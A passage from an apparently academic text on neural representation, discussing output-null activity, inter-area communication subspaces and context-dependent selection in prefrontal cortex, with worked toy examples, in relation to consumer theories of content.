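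Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026) review similar conflicts in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* and conclude that circuits often, but not always, use precise timing. They also describe experiments in which rats learned to tell whether electrical pulses at two points in the cortex were simultaneous. The rats could detect a gap of 1 millisecond in the somatosensory cortex, 3 in the auditory cortex and 15 in the visual cortex. This shows that later circuits can use such precise timing when training requires it. It doesn't show whether they use it to judge a natural texture, so an experimenter needs recordings of normal activity as well as interventions.

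In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe four properties that support the claim that a neural response represents a feature, one of which is causal use. A response is sensitive to a feature if it carries much of the information about it, and specific to the feature if the feature explains most of the response's variation. It is invariant if other features don't change the response when the value of the represented feature is fixed. It is functional if other brain processes use the information it carries about the feature. They hold that use implies causation, so intersection information can support a claim of functionality but can't establish it. They cite the MT experiment as strong evidence because the intervention acted directly on the response.

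Sensitivity is the mutual information divided by the uncertainty about the feature, and specificity is the mutual information divided by the total variability of the response. For n₁ and X, the values above give a sensitivity of 0.5/1 = ½. The variability of n₁ is 1.5 bits, so specificity is 0.5/1.5 = ⅓. The results for Y are the same. Only the combination of X and Y explains all the variation in n₁, which is why Pohl and colleagues write that a response with mixed selectivity is specific only to a combination of features. The sum n₁ + n₂, by contrast, is fully sensitive and fully specific to X.

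These scores give some support to assigning n₁ a joint content, or to assigning content to the sum instead. They aren't decisive, because Pohl and colleagues don't claim that representation requires a particular set of scores. Functionality, the property that matters most to a consumer theory, also depends on facts about n₁'s targets that sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

### Putting a target in place of the choice

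Intersection information is specific to a task and to the features the experimenter varies in it. A neuron with none in a colour task might have a great deal in a motion task. Pohl and colleagues give the example of apples that are ripe when red and unripe when green. A neuron that responds only to colour will seem to carry information about ripeness, and the decision to eat will seem to depend on that information. Only apples that are green and ripe, or red and unripe, can separate colour from ripeness.

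The estimated fraction of information that an animal uses can also depend on how shared information is defined. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains that classical information theory doesn't provide a definition, so researchers have to add one, and several are available.

This measure also differs from content in a more basic way, because mutual information ignores whether a choice is correct. If a rat learned to always go to the unrewarded spout, its choices would carry as much information about the texture as perfect choices would, and intersection information would be the same. The simpler count of trials with correct decoding and a correct choice does distinguish the two cases, but only because the experimenter has specified which choice is correct. A theory of content has to explain what makes a response correct for the animal or circuit itself.

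For readout-relative content, the most important limitation is that a choice is made by the whole animal, not by a particular circuit. Suppose n₁ has intersection information for X when an animal reports motion and for Y when it reports colour. The same behaviour could come from two circuits that read the population with different weights, or from a single circuit that receives both variables and uses whichever the task requires.

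Pica and colleagues suggest a way to tell these possibilities apart, which is to replace the choice C with the activity of a second area. The measure then gives the part of the stimulus information in one area that reaches another. For n₁, with the eye circuit's total n₁ + n₂ or the food circuit's total n₁ − n₂ in place of the choice, the results are:

| Feature | Eye circuit | Food circuit |
|---|---|---|
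| Motion, X | ½ bit | 0 |
| Colour, Y | 0 | ½ bit |

For the pair together, each ½ bit becomes 1 bit. Readout-relative content predicts this pattern, which whole-animal behaviour alone could not reveal. But the pattern is still a correlation, and a neuron that carried information about X without any connection to the eye circuit could also produce the first row. The ½ bits also would not show that n₁ alone has a complete content for either circuit.

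A related measure counts information about a feature as transferred only if the sending area had it first and the receiving area did not already have it. Lorenz and colleagues applied this measure to electrical recordings from the scalps of 15 people detecting faces in partly masked images. Overall, signals seemed to pass in both directions between the two sides of the brain. But information about whether the face's left eye was visible passed only from the right side to the left, and information about the right eye passed only from the left side to the right. A measure of total signalling would have missed this difference in content.

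Interventions can also target a particular receiver. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating monkeys' frontal eye field, an area involved in directing the eyes, increased the information about visual features in neurons of the visual area V4. The effect was in V4 itself, so the researchers didn't have to infer it from the monkeys' behaviour.

An experimenter would have to control both neurons to test n₁'s targets in this way, because changing n₁ alone changes both totals. Raising both rates equally would change only the eye circuit's total, and raising n₁ while lowering n₂ by the same amount would change only the food circuit's.

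## Activity that a given target does not read

The eye circuit does not read a change in n₁ and n₂ that alters only the food circuit's total. Neuroscientists have studied such unread activity mostly in movement control, where they can record both the neurons and the muscles.

Suppose that two neurons drive a muscle whose force follows r₁ + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are now the neurons' firing rates, again as departures from rest. The force is 2 at (1, 1), at (2, 0) and at (5, −3). Any state of the pair splits into a part along the diagonal (1, 1), which affects the force, and a part along (1, −1), which does not:

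(r₁, r₂) = ½(r₁ + r₂) × (1, 1) + ½(r₁ − r₂) × (1, −1)

For (5, −3), the two parts are (1, 1) and (4, −4). Neuroscientists call (1, 1) the output-potent part and (4, −4) the output-null part.

With more neurons and several muscles, the forces are x = W r, where r is the list of firing rates, x is the list of forces, and each row of the matrix W contains one muscle's weights. A change in the rates is output-null if W turns it into a list of zeros, and all such changes form the null space of W. If there are n neurons and m muscles, and no muscle's weights are a weighted sum of the others', the null space has n − m dimensions. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, count about thirty muscles in the arm and hand. Tens of thousands of spinal neurons control these muscles, and millions of cortical neurons influence the spinal neurons, so a vast number of cortical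 states could produce the same movement.

The null space also depends on which targets W includes. Suppose three neurons produce a force of r₁ + r₂ in one muscle and r₂ + r₃ in another. Raising r₃ alone is null for the first muscle but not for the second. The change (1, −1, 1) is null for both. If a third target receives r₁ alone, that change affects it, and every other change in the three rates also affects at least one of the three targets.

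### Preparing to reach without moving

Neurons in the motor areas of the cortex become active well before a movement, while the animal is holding still. Many of them are in primary motor cortex and dorsal premotor cortex, which both send signals to the spinal cord. For a long time the standard explanation was that this preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to make the muscles contract. In 2014 Kaufman and colleagues proposed instead that the preparatory activity's effects on the muscles cancel out. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes and criticises their experiment.

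The monkeys made straight and curved reaches from a central point to a target. During a delay, they could see the target but had to keep their eyes on the centre and wait for a signal before moving. Kaufman and colleagues recorded neurons in both areas along with the electrical activity of the arm muscles. They condensed the neurons' activity into a few principal components, which are weighted sums of the firing rates that capture as much of the variation as possible. They used regression to find the matrix W that best predicted muscle activity from these components during the movement.

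Kaufman and colleagues then applied the same W to neural activity from the delay. The muscle activity it predicted was close to zero, not the weaker version of movement activity that would be expected if preparation were a weaker version of movement. The neurons' activity varied a good deal during the delay, but mostly in null directions, and it moved into potent directions when the reach began. When they repeated the analysis with premotor cortex as the source and primary motor cortex as the target, preparatory activity again tended to cancel out, which helps explain why primary motor cortex shows less of it.

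These results are consistent with preparation and movement sharing many directions, as long as preparation avoids the few that drive the muscles. Later recordings of 225 neurons in the same two areas suggest a more complete separation. Most neurons were active in both periods, so preparation and movement did not use separate groups of neurons. But neurons that behaved alike during preparation often behaved differently during movement. The similarity between two neurons in one period accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their similarity in the other. The ten principal components that best described activity during preparation captured very little of the activity during movement, and vice versa.

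Chance alone would produce some separation. In a space with 100 axes, two directions picked at random usually meet at more than 80 degrees. However, the preparatory and movement directions were closer to right angles than random directions drawn from the space the recorded activity occupied. The two sets were also linked, since a single linear transformation could account for the flow of activity from one to the other just before the reach.

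The pair that drives the muscle shows how such a link could work. Suppose the connections between the two neurons change both rates to ½(r₁ − r₂) when the signal to move arrives. If the rates were (4, −4) during the delay, they become (4, 4) and the force rises from 0 to 8. If they were (1, −1), they become (1, 1) and the force rises only to 2. The difference between the rates during the delay therefore determines how hard the muscle pulls later, even though it has no effect on the muscle at the time.

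This use of null directions may extend beyond preparation. According to *Motor Networks*, a commentary on simulations by Schimel and colleagues, inputs can change activity in motor cortex without immediately changing its output, yet make a later output easier to produce. The commentary suggests that the brain may do this when it corrects a movement, cancels one or strings several together.

Activity that one set of muscles does not read may be driving another set at the same time. The results in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* are consistent with the idea that activity related to the right arm is null for the muscles of the left arm, and vice versa. If so, small contractions in the resting arm should accompany small changes in neural activity along the directions that arm's muscles read. Testing this prediction requires recording the muscles and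 a large population of neurons simultaneously.

### Fitted weights and known weights

Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate W from correlations, and Lebedev doubts that it describes real connections. Neurons and muscles can vary together because they share an input, even if the neurons don't drive the muscles. A fitted readout may also fail outside the conditions used to fit it, as a decoder trained on walking forwards typically does on walking backwards. Lebedev therefore isn't surprised that weights fitted to the reach gave almost no output during the delay, but is more surprised by how much activity there was in the null space.

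Lebedev also points to a conflict with earlier experiments by Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues, who used a similar weighted sum. They gave each neuron in primary motor cortex an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled it by the neuron's firing rate and added the arrows. During the delay, the sum already pointed in the direction of the coming reach. At least some of the preparatory activity was therefore in directions that were potent for their readout, although that readout gave the direction of the reach rather than muscle activity.

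Eye movements might explain the disagreement. Kaufman's monkeys had to look at the centre during the delay, while Georgopoulos's could look at the target. Both gaze and attention affect neurons in these areas, so the null activity in Kaufman's experiment might partly reflect monkeys attending to one place while looking at another. Alternatively, the arrows in Georgopoulos's experiments might have matched across the two periods because the monkeys were looking at the target in both. Lebedev suggests having the monkeys look at one point throughout the trial, including during the reach.

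With a brain-computer interface, experimenters set the readout themselves, so they don't need to estimate it. Hennig and colleagues recorded 85 to 94 neural units in the primary motor cortex of each of three macaques and used the activity to move a cursor on a screen. They found the ten dimensions that described most of the activity the units shared, and chose two of them to control the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. The other eight were null for the cursor by construction.

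They wanted to know whether activity in the eight null dimensions was free to vary. In each session the monkeys used one mapping from activity to cursor velocity and then learned another, which used a different pair of dimensions. Hennig and colleagues tried to predict the null activity under the second mapping from several hypotheses. An error of 0% would mean that the predicted distribution matched the observed one perfectly, and 100% would mean that it did not match at all:

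| Hypothesis about activity in the null dimensions | Average error |
|---|---|
| The brain uses as few spikes as possible | 73% |
| All physiologically possible values are equally likely | 57% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to a fixed baseline | 31% |
| Activity varies as it did under the first mapping, whatever the cursor is doing | 24% |
| The monkey reuses its earlier activity for the same movement, correcting only what the cursor reads | 17% |
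| Each potent state comes with the same null activity as before | 13% |

Limited data alone would produce an error of about 7%. The last hypothesis predicted best in 41 of 42 sessions. When the monkeys needed a certain state in the two potent dimensions, they also produced the null activity that had accompanied that state under the earlier mapping, when other dimensions controlled the cursor. A circuit therefore cannot use null activity for arbitrary computation while keeping its output the same.

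Hennig and colleagues also looked at the dimensions that moved the cursor under the first mapping but not under the second. Activity in these dimensions continued to vary almost as much as before, so an observer who saw only the neurons could easily have missed that the cursor no longer responded to them. If content depends on how the cursor uses the activity, the content changed even though the activity hardly did.

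The experiment doesn't settle Lebedev's question about the muscles, because a computer, not the spinal cord, read the activity. The recorded neurons also kept their natural connections to other cells, so activity that had no effect on the cursor may still have affected those cells.

### Other ways to hold a movement back

The brain seems to prepare some eye movements without confining the preparatory activity to a null space. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, recorded neurons in a part of the frontal eye fields that helps control smooth pursuit, in which the eyes follow a moving object. The firing rates of many of these neurons rose steadily while the monkeys looked at a stationary spot and waited for it to move.

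Darlington and Lisberger gave each neuron two weights, one for horizontal and one for vertical eye velocity, and fitted them to pursuit in eight directions. They applied these weights to activity from the waiting period, much as Kaufman and colleagues had done for reaching. The weights predicted that the eyes would move at about 3 degrees per second in the direction of the coming target, but the eyes were still. The preparatory activity was therefore partly in potent directions. Its main direction was about 65 degrees from the main pursuit direction, so the two partly overlapped.

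The eyes may stay still because the signal sets a gain rather than commanding a movement. In a simple version, eye velocity is g × v, where v is the visual motion and g is set by the frontal signal. If nothing on the screen is moving, v is 0, so eye velocity is 0 however large g becomes. To test this, Darlington and Lisberger moved the target for 50 milliseconds at different times during the wait. The motion was always the same, but the eyes responded more strongly as the preparatory activity grew. They also responded more when the monkeys expected fast targets (3.0 degrees per second on average) than when they expected slow ones (2.3).

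Saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes, depend on a third mechanism. Brainstem cells called omnipause neurons block the movement until they stop firing, so preparatory signals can build up without triggering a saccade.

These cases complicate the idea of unread activity. In the linear model, a change along a null direction has no effect, whatever the other inputs are. With a gain, the same change in the frontal signal has no effect while v is 0 and a large effect when the target moves. Still eyes therefore don't show that the pursuit system does not read the signal, since its past readings explain why the signal now prepares it for fast or slow targets.

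Recordings from across the mouse brain favour the null-space account for licking. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) trained 15 mice to keep still while watching a drifting pattern whose speed fluctuated, and to lick when its speed showed a sustained increase. They recorded 15,406 units in 51 regions. In each region, they looked for the directions in which activity best matched that of the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and treated the directions at right angles to these as null.

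Before a lick, preparatory activity was mostly in null directions in all the regions analysed. When the lick began, activity moved into the movement directions almost simultaneously across the brain, and null activity fell sharply in most regions that had preparatory activity. Brief increases in the pattern's speed, too small to trigger a lick by themselves, also moved activity along the main null direction in most regions outside the early visual system. Evidence could therefore accumulate over a few tenths of a second without making the mouse lick too soon.

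This null activity depended on what the mice had learned. Untrained mice saw the same patterns but received rewards at random. In frontal motor cortex and several other regions where trained mice had neurons that responded clearly to the speed changes, the researchers found none in the untrained mice. The movement directions were still estimated with a statistical fit, so Lebedev's worry about fitted weights applies here too. Together with the pursuit results, these recordings suggest that keeping activity in null directions is a common way to hold back a movement, but not the only one.

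### What one visual area passes to another

A brain area can be a target, just as a muscle can. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) studied how activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, relates to activity in the next area, V2. They recorded both areas at once in macaques and analysed how activity fluctuated from trial to trial when the stimulus was the same.

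*Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018) describes a regression that finds, for each V2 neuron, the weights on the V1 neurons that best predict its activity. Those weights define a direction in V1's activity space. Suppose we record three V1 neurons and the directions for all the V2 neurons lie in one plane. A change in V1 activity at right angles to that plane then predicts no change in V2. Semedo calls the directions in the plane predictive and those outside it private.

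Reduced-rank regression predicts all the V2 neurons from a shared, limited set of dimensions of V1 activity. The researcher increases the number of dimensions until the predictions are as good as those of an unrestricted regression. On average, 2.2 dimensions of V1 activity were enough to predict V2, but predicting a second group of V1 neurons took 3.5. Simpler activity in V2 does not explain this difference, because by a separate measure V2 activity had about 5.0 dimensions, compared with 3.7 for the second V1 group.

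The largest fluctuations that V1 neurons shared were not the ones that best predicted V2 activity, so an experimenter who looked only for the most prominent patterns in V1 would get a poor idea of what reaches V2. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes low-dimensional channels like the one from V1 to V2 as a frequent finding between pairs of brain regions. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces the difference between V1–V2 and V1–V1 communication in a model circuit.

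It is harder to show that V2 does not read the private dimensions. The predictions of V2 activity scored only about 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Semedo's simulations suggest that random variation in spiking, or the small number of recorded neurons, could explain such a low score. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* uses recordings with 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2, a tiny fraction of each area. Semedo's method also found only one predictive dimension on average with 100 trials, and more as the number of trials increased. Some apparently private dimensions may therefore have weak effects on V2, or affect unrecorded V2 neurons.

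Correlations also don't show which area influences the other. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity*, the main V1–V2 correlation was strongest when V2 lagged by 2 to 3 milliseconds, which fits the time a signal takes to travel directly from V1 to V2. Signals from V2 to V1 involved different patterns. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording the other. Each area affected the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. A single matrix W may therefore average over several short-lived readouts.

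The V1 dimensions that best predicted V2 activity differed from those that best predicted the activity of other V1 neurons. V1 activity also related differently to V2 neurons that respond to another part of the visual field. If these correlations reflect real influence, much of the V1 activity that is private with respect to one group of V2 neurons still affects neurons elsewhere.

### Activity that no target reads

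During the delay, preparatory activity carries information about the coming reach that the muscles don't read. This seems at first to be a problem for consumer theories, because if the muscles were the activity's only consumer, it would have no content about the reach.

The local circuit is another consumer. When the pair waits at (4, −4), the total of 0 means, in effect, that the muscle should not pull yet. For the circuit that will produce the movement, the difference of 8 means that the force should be 8 after the signal. This consumer is the same two neurons at a later time, but that need not disqualify it, since a person can write a note in the morning and act on it in the evening. In both cases, the later use can succeed or fail. The reach, for example, can hit or miss the target.

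Noise during the delay can affect the muscle without affecting the plan, or the reverse. If noise adds 1 to both rates, the pair moves to (5, −3). The muscle twitches with a force of 2, but the difference is still 8, so the later reach is correct. If noise adds 1 to r₁ and subtracts 1 from r₂, the pair moves to (5, −5). The muscle stays still, but the later force is 10 instead of 8.

Activity with no consumer at all would be different. A third neuron might fire at a rate that follows the target's colour but have no effect on the muscle or on any other cell. An experimenter could decode the colour from its rate, but on a consumer theory the neuron would represent nothing.

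It isn't clear that brains contain such activity. The nearest example comes from the model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, where preparatory activity has to reach the right values only in the dimensions that affect the future movement. It can fluctuate freely in the rest, because fluctuations there affect neither the current output nor the coming reach. This would explain why activity just before a reach differs after short and long delays even when the monkey makes the same movement.

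Even in that case, "unread" may be too strong, because a fluctuation can pass between neurons inside the circuit and die out before it reaches the muscles. Other cells receive it, but it does not contribute to the movement. Consumer theories require that a target use the activity as well as receive it, so they also deny content to this fluctuation unless some other target uses it.

To show that nothing reads a pattern of activity, experimenters would have to know all the population's targets, and none of these experiments recorded more than a small sample of them. The example with three neurons also suggests that exactly null activity should be rare, because each additional target with independent weights removes a dimension from the null space that all the targets share, and a cortical neuron may have thousands of targets. Activity in some directions may still affect the targets too weakly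 to change what they do.

A direction that nothing uses can also acquire a use. When Hennig and colleagues changed the mapping, the monkeys learned to steer the cursor with dimensions that had been null for it before. On a theory that bases content on learned use, activity in those dimensions gained content for cursor control only as the monkeys learned. The activity was usable from the start, in Baker and colleagues' sense, because the monkeys could already produce it and only had to learn its new effect on the cursor.

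## Readouts that change with the task

Hennig and colleagues' monkeys needed practice to use a new set of dimensions. An animal that already knows two tasks can switch between them much faster. If it judges the motion of dots on one trial and their colour on another, its brain has to stop using one variable and start using the other without growing new connections. This is a hard case for theories that base content on use, because a population's activity may follow colour on every trial while the brain uses colour only on some.

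### Motion or colour, on cue

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots for three-quarters of a second. Some dots drifted together to the left or right, and one colour outnumbered the other. The shape and colour of the mark the monkeys fixed their eyes on indicated whether to judge the dots' motion or their colour. After a delay, they answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite eye movements in the two tasks.

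The experimenters varied the strength of the motion and colour signals independently. The cued signal strongly affected the monkeys' choices, while the other had only a weak effect.

The recordings, made in and around the frontal eye field, included 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units, which are signals from neighbouring cells that the electrode can't separate. Most responded to more than one of four variables: motion, colour, the cue and the upcoming choice. A few responded to only one, but they didn't form a distinct group.

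Mante and colleagues reduced the activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find four directions at right angles, one for each variable. While the dots were on the screen, activity moved gradually along the choice direction, in opposite ways for the two targets. It also bulged along the motion and colour directions, more so when the signal was stronger. These directions hardly changed between the two tasks.

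The bulges were also nearly as large when the variable was irrelevant. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed activity further along the motion direction than medium motion it was supposed to judge. Yet the strong motion barely affected the choice, while the medium motion had a large effect. The size of the signal in prefrontal cortex therefore can't explain which variable the monkey used.

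The evidence is weaker for colour than for motion. In monkey F, the colour signal lay mostly along the choice direction, so the finding that irrelevant colour reaches prefrontal cortex depends on monkey A. The experimenters recorded most units in separate sessions and combined them afterwards, so the paths through activity space are averages over many trials and don't show the state of a whole population at any one moment.

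In the original analysis, the bulges shrank before the dots disappeared, which suggested that the motion and colour signals were brief. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the same recordings and allowed each variable to have several directions. Every variable needed at least two directions, and at least three in monkey A. Information about motion and colour, whether relevant or not, first appeared along one direction and then rotated into others, where it persisted. A decoder that used only the first direction would have missed information that was still in the population.

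### A line attractor and a selection vector

To find out how a circuit could receive both signals but use only one, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, in which the units send signals back to one another. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue, and had to output +1 or −1. It used the same fixed output weights for both tasks. The training specified the correct answers but not how to reach them, and the trained network reproduced the main patterns in the monkeys' prefrontal activity.

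The network stored its developing choice on a line attractor, a line of states in activity space where activity stays put if no input arrives. Activity anywhere else moves back to the line. The position on the line represents the running total of the evidence, and the two ends correspond to the two choices. The network had a separate line for each task, but the two lines ran in nearly the same direction.

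A brief input knocks the activity off the line, and the network's own dynamics bring it back, though not necessarily to where it started. Close to the line, these dynamics are approximately linear:

dr/dt = M r

Here r is the list of firing rates, measured from a point on the line, and M is a matrix that describes how the units affect one another. Activity on the line doesn't change, so the line's direction ρ satisfies M ρ = 0, which makes ρ a right eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 0. The selection vector s is the matching left eigenvector, so s M = 0. The rate of change of s · r is s · M r = 0, so s · r stays constant while the rest of the activity decays. If we scale s so that s · ρ = 1, an input in direction i eventually moves the activity along the line by s · i.

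The pair n₁ and n₂ can work in this way if n₁ stores the choice and n₂ is only a temporary signal. As before, motion (X) moves the pair along (1, 1) and colour (Y) moves it along (1, −1). Suppose that the cue changes the effect of n₂ on n₁:

Motion task: dn₁/dt = n₂ and dn₂/dt = −n₂

Colour task: dn₁/dt = −n₂ and dn₂/dt = −n₂

In both tasks, n₂ decays to zero and states with n₂ = 0 do not change, so the line attractor is the n₁ axis. As n₂ decays, it excites n₁ in the motion task, raising it by the starting value of n₂, and inhibits n₁ in the colour task, lowering it by the same amount. The selection vector is therefore (1, 1) in the motion task and (1, −1) in the colour task.

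Starting from (0, 0), three brief inputs have these effects:

| Input | Change in the pair | n₁ just afterwards | n₁ later, motion task | n₁ later, colour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only (X = 2, Y = 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour only (X = 0, Y = 2) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both (X = 1, Y = −1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the third row, the same state, (0, 1), leads to opposite choices. *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* (Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar pattern, in which the first response depended on the stimulus but then developed into different states according to the current rule.

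The first two rows match what Mante and colleagues saw when they gave their network brief pulses. Relevant and irrelevant pulses at first moved the activity similar distances along the line. The dynamics then increased the effect of the relevant pulse and reversed that of the irrelevant one.

The example changes the connection from n₂ to n₁ by hand, but the trained network's connections stayed fixed. Its units were nonlinear, so the cue could change how strongly they responded to further input, and therefore the matrix M. In the example, a cue could similarly change n₂'s effect on n₁ if n₂ reached n₁ through two other cells, one exciting n₁ and the other inhibiting it, and the cue silenced one of them.

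### Other ways to ignore colour

A selection vector that turns between tasks is only one way to make colour matter in one task and not the other. The brain could block the colour signal before it reaches the population, or the signal could arrive along a different direction in each task. Or the target could change the weights it uses to read the population, which would amount to switching from the eye circuit's sum to the food circuit's difference.

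Each of these can produce the same final result for a colour input of Y = 2. The selection vector is (1, 1) in every row of the table except the first and last. In the last row, the pair holds its state, and the output is a weighted sum of both rates rather than n₁ alone.

| What differs between the motion and colour tasks | Output just after the input (motion task, colour task) | Output later (motion task, colour task) |
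|---|---|---|
| Selection vector: (1, 1), then (1, −1) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Input changes at right angles to the line: (1, −1), then (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Input changes along the line: (1, −1), then (3, −1) | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Input blocked when irrelevant: (0, 0), then (2, 0) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Output weights: (1, 1), then (1, −1) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Mante and colleagues argued that their recordings ruled out all the alternatives they considered. Irrelevant signals reached prefrontal cortex, so the brain hadn't blocked them. The motion, colour and choice directions also stayed nearly the same across tasks, which counted against changes in the input directions or the output weights.

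Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), who include Mante and Sussillo, reopened the question in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. They started from the requirement that s · i must be larger when a variable is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the tasks always splits into two parts:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The bar means the average over the two tasks, and Δ the difference between them. The first part comes from changes in the input, and the second from changes in the selection vector. In the first row of the table, the input is (1, −1) in both tasks and Δs is (0, −2), so the first part is 0 and the second is 2. In the second row, these two values are swapped. A real circuit can combine both kinds of change.

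A small change in the input can be enough if it lies in the right direction. Suppose that n₂ has ten times as strong an effect on n₁, so that the selection vector is (1, 10) in both tasks. A colour input of (1, −0.1) then has no lasting effect, but one of (1, 0.1) moves n₁ by 2. An experimenter who compared the two inputs could easily conclude that they had the same direction.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the task, and most of them relied on changes in the selection vector, as Mante's network had. But they could also build networks that used any other mixture of the two parts, and these produced average paths much like the monkeys'. The networks that training produces are therefore a poor guide to which mechanism the brain uses. The 2013 analysis also couldn't have revealed changes in the input, because of how it described the network's dynamics.

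Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. They fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal activity in monkeys, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed between tasks and one in which the inputs changed subtly. Both fitted equally well.

### Differences between animals and brain areas

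The second column of the table suggests a way to narrow down the possibilities. The output differs between tasks immediately if the input changes along the line, but the difference takes time to develop if the selection vector turns or the input changes at right angles to the line.

Pagan and colleagues tested this in rats. On each trial, a rat heard short tones for 1.3 seconds at 40 per second, each high or low and from the left or right. In some blocks of trials the rats had to report whether more tones came from the left or the right, and in others whether more were high or low. The experimenters recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. Because they knew when each tone occurred, they could estimate its separate effect on neural activity.

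All the rats did the task well, but they differed in how quickly the effects of relevant and irrelevant tones diverged. The difference appeared almost at once in some cases and grew gradually in others. A single rat could even show one pattern for location and another for pitch.

These differences also appeared in behaviour. If selection is slow, a tone just before the decision should have nearly the same influence whether it is relevant or not, because the dynamics haven't had time to act on it. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural effect using tones from the first half of each sound and the effect on choices using tones from the second half. The two measures were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73). However, the method can't distinguish a turning selection vector from an input change at right angles to the line, because both are slow.

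Changed output weights seem unlikely in these rats, since the choice directions in the two tasks differed by only 1.6 degrees on average. But Pagan and colleagues also discuss a study of monkey parietal cortex in which the choice direction did rotate between tasks. Coding directions in the frontal eye field may sometimes change between tasks too. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) recorded from this area in two monkeys that did two attention tasks and a memory task (*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*). Some of the information about position was independent of the task, but some required a different readout in each task.

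There is also evidence that some brains block irrelevant signals early. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from rats that responded to either the pitch or the location of a sound. The primary auditory cortex carried both features along directions that stayed the same across tasks, and the relevant feature along an extra direction. The medial prefrontal cortex carried only the relevant feature.

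Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found a mixture of weaker signals and changed routes. Two monkeys saw objects that varied in colour from red to green and in shape from a "bunny" to a "tee". They switched between three tasks without a cue to tell them which was in force:

| Task | Upper left | Lower right | Upper right | Lower left |
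|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, first pair of targets | Bunny | Tee | – | – |
| Colour, first pair of targets | Green | Red | – | – |
| Colour, second pair of targets | – | – | Red | Green |

A decoder trained on prefrontal activity in one colour task could identify colours in the other, although the two tasks required different eye movements. In each task, the colour signal along this shared direction predicted only which of the two targets in use the eyes would move to. Because the tasks connected the same coding direction to different movements, its use was readout-relative across successive tasks rather than in two circuits at once.

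The prefrontal colour signal was weaker in the shape task. When the monkeys switched from the shape task to a colour task, with a block of the other colour task in between, decoding of colour rose from 64% to 69% as they worked out the new rule, while decoding of shape fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. In the anterior inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, the strength of the colour and shape signals didn't change with the task.

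A signal's strength doesn't determine its effect, so a weaker colour signal would not be enough to explain why the monkeys ignored colour. If the selection vector is (1, 1), an input of (3, −3) has no lasting effect, while an input of (1, 1), which is a third as large, moves n₁ by 2. To explain why an animal ignores a variable, experimenters also need to know how the receiving circuit responds to it. Nobody has yet measured a selection vector directly in an animal doing such a task.

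### Whether the colour content lapses

If the brain blocks colour before it reaches a population, that population has no colour signal to interpret. The question about content arises when the colour signal reaches the population but the circuit doesn't use it. Suppose the pair is at (0, 1) on a motion trial, so X = 1 and Y = −1. The selection vector is (1, 1), so n₁ settles at 1 and the animal correctly chooses the right-hand target. Does the state (0, 1) still mean "Y is −1", as it would on a colour trial?

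If noise affects only the colour signal and moves the pair to (½, ½), the animal still chooses correctly. The state is wrong only if it still represents colour, in which case the difference should be −1 but is 0.

On a theory that considers only current use, the colour content disappears as soon as the cue signals a motion trial, and the noise causes no misrepresentation. The theory has the advantage of assigning content only where it helps explain what the animal is doing, but it implies that the same activity, along the same direction, gains and loses its content from one trial to the next.

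It is also unclear what counts as current use. Colour slightly affected the monkeys' choices even in the motion task, and Hacohen and Vishne, who use the experiment to argue against naturalistic theories of content, point out that both variables affected behaviour in both tasks. But colour can improve a choice on a motion trial only by luck. If every effect counted as use, the signal would have colour content on motion trials because the monkey had failed to ignore colour.

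In the motion task, after a colour input of (1, −1), the circuit cancels the unwanted change in n₁ by adding n₂, which works only because n₂ also carries colour. But the circuit chooses correctly because n₁ + n₂ matches X. By the standard that Artiga takes from Millikan, colour isn't part of the least detailed explanation of that success, so the cancelling doesn't give the colour signal a colour content.

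A theory based on learning history gives a different answer. During training, the monkeys earned rewards in the colour task because n₁ − n₂ matched Y. If those successes fixed the content, the state still means "Y is −1" on a motion trial, and the noisy state is false, although the error does no harm. Similarly, a vervet's leopard call still means "leopard" even if a listener that is already in a tree does nothing.

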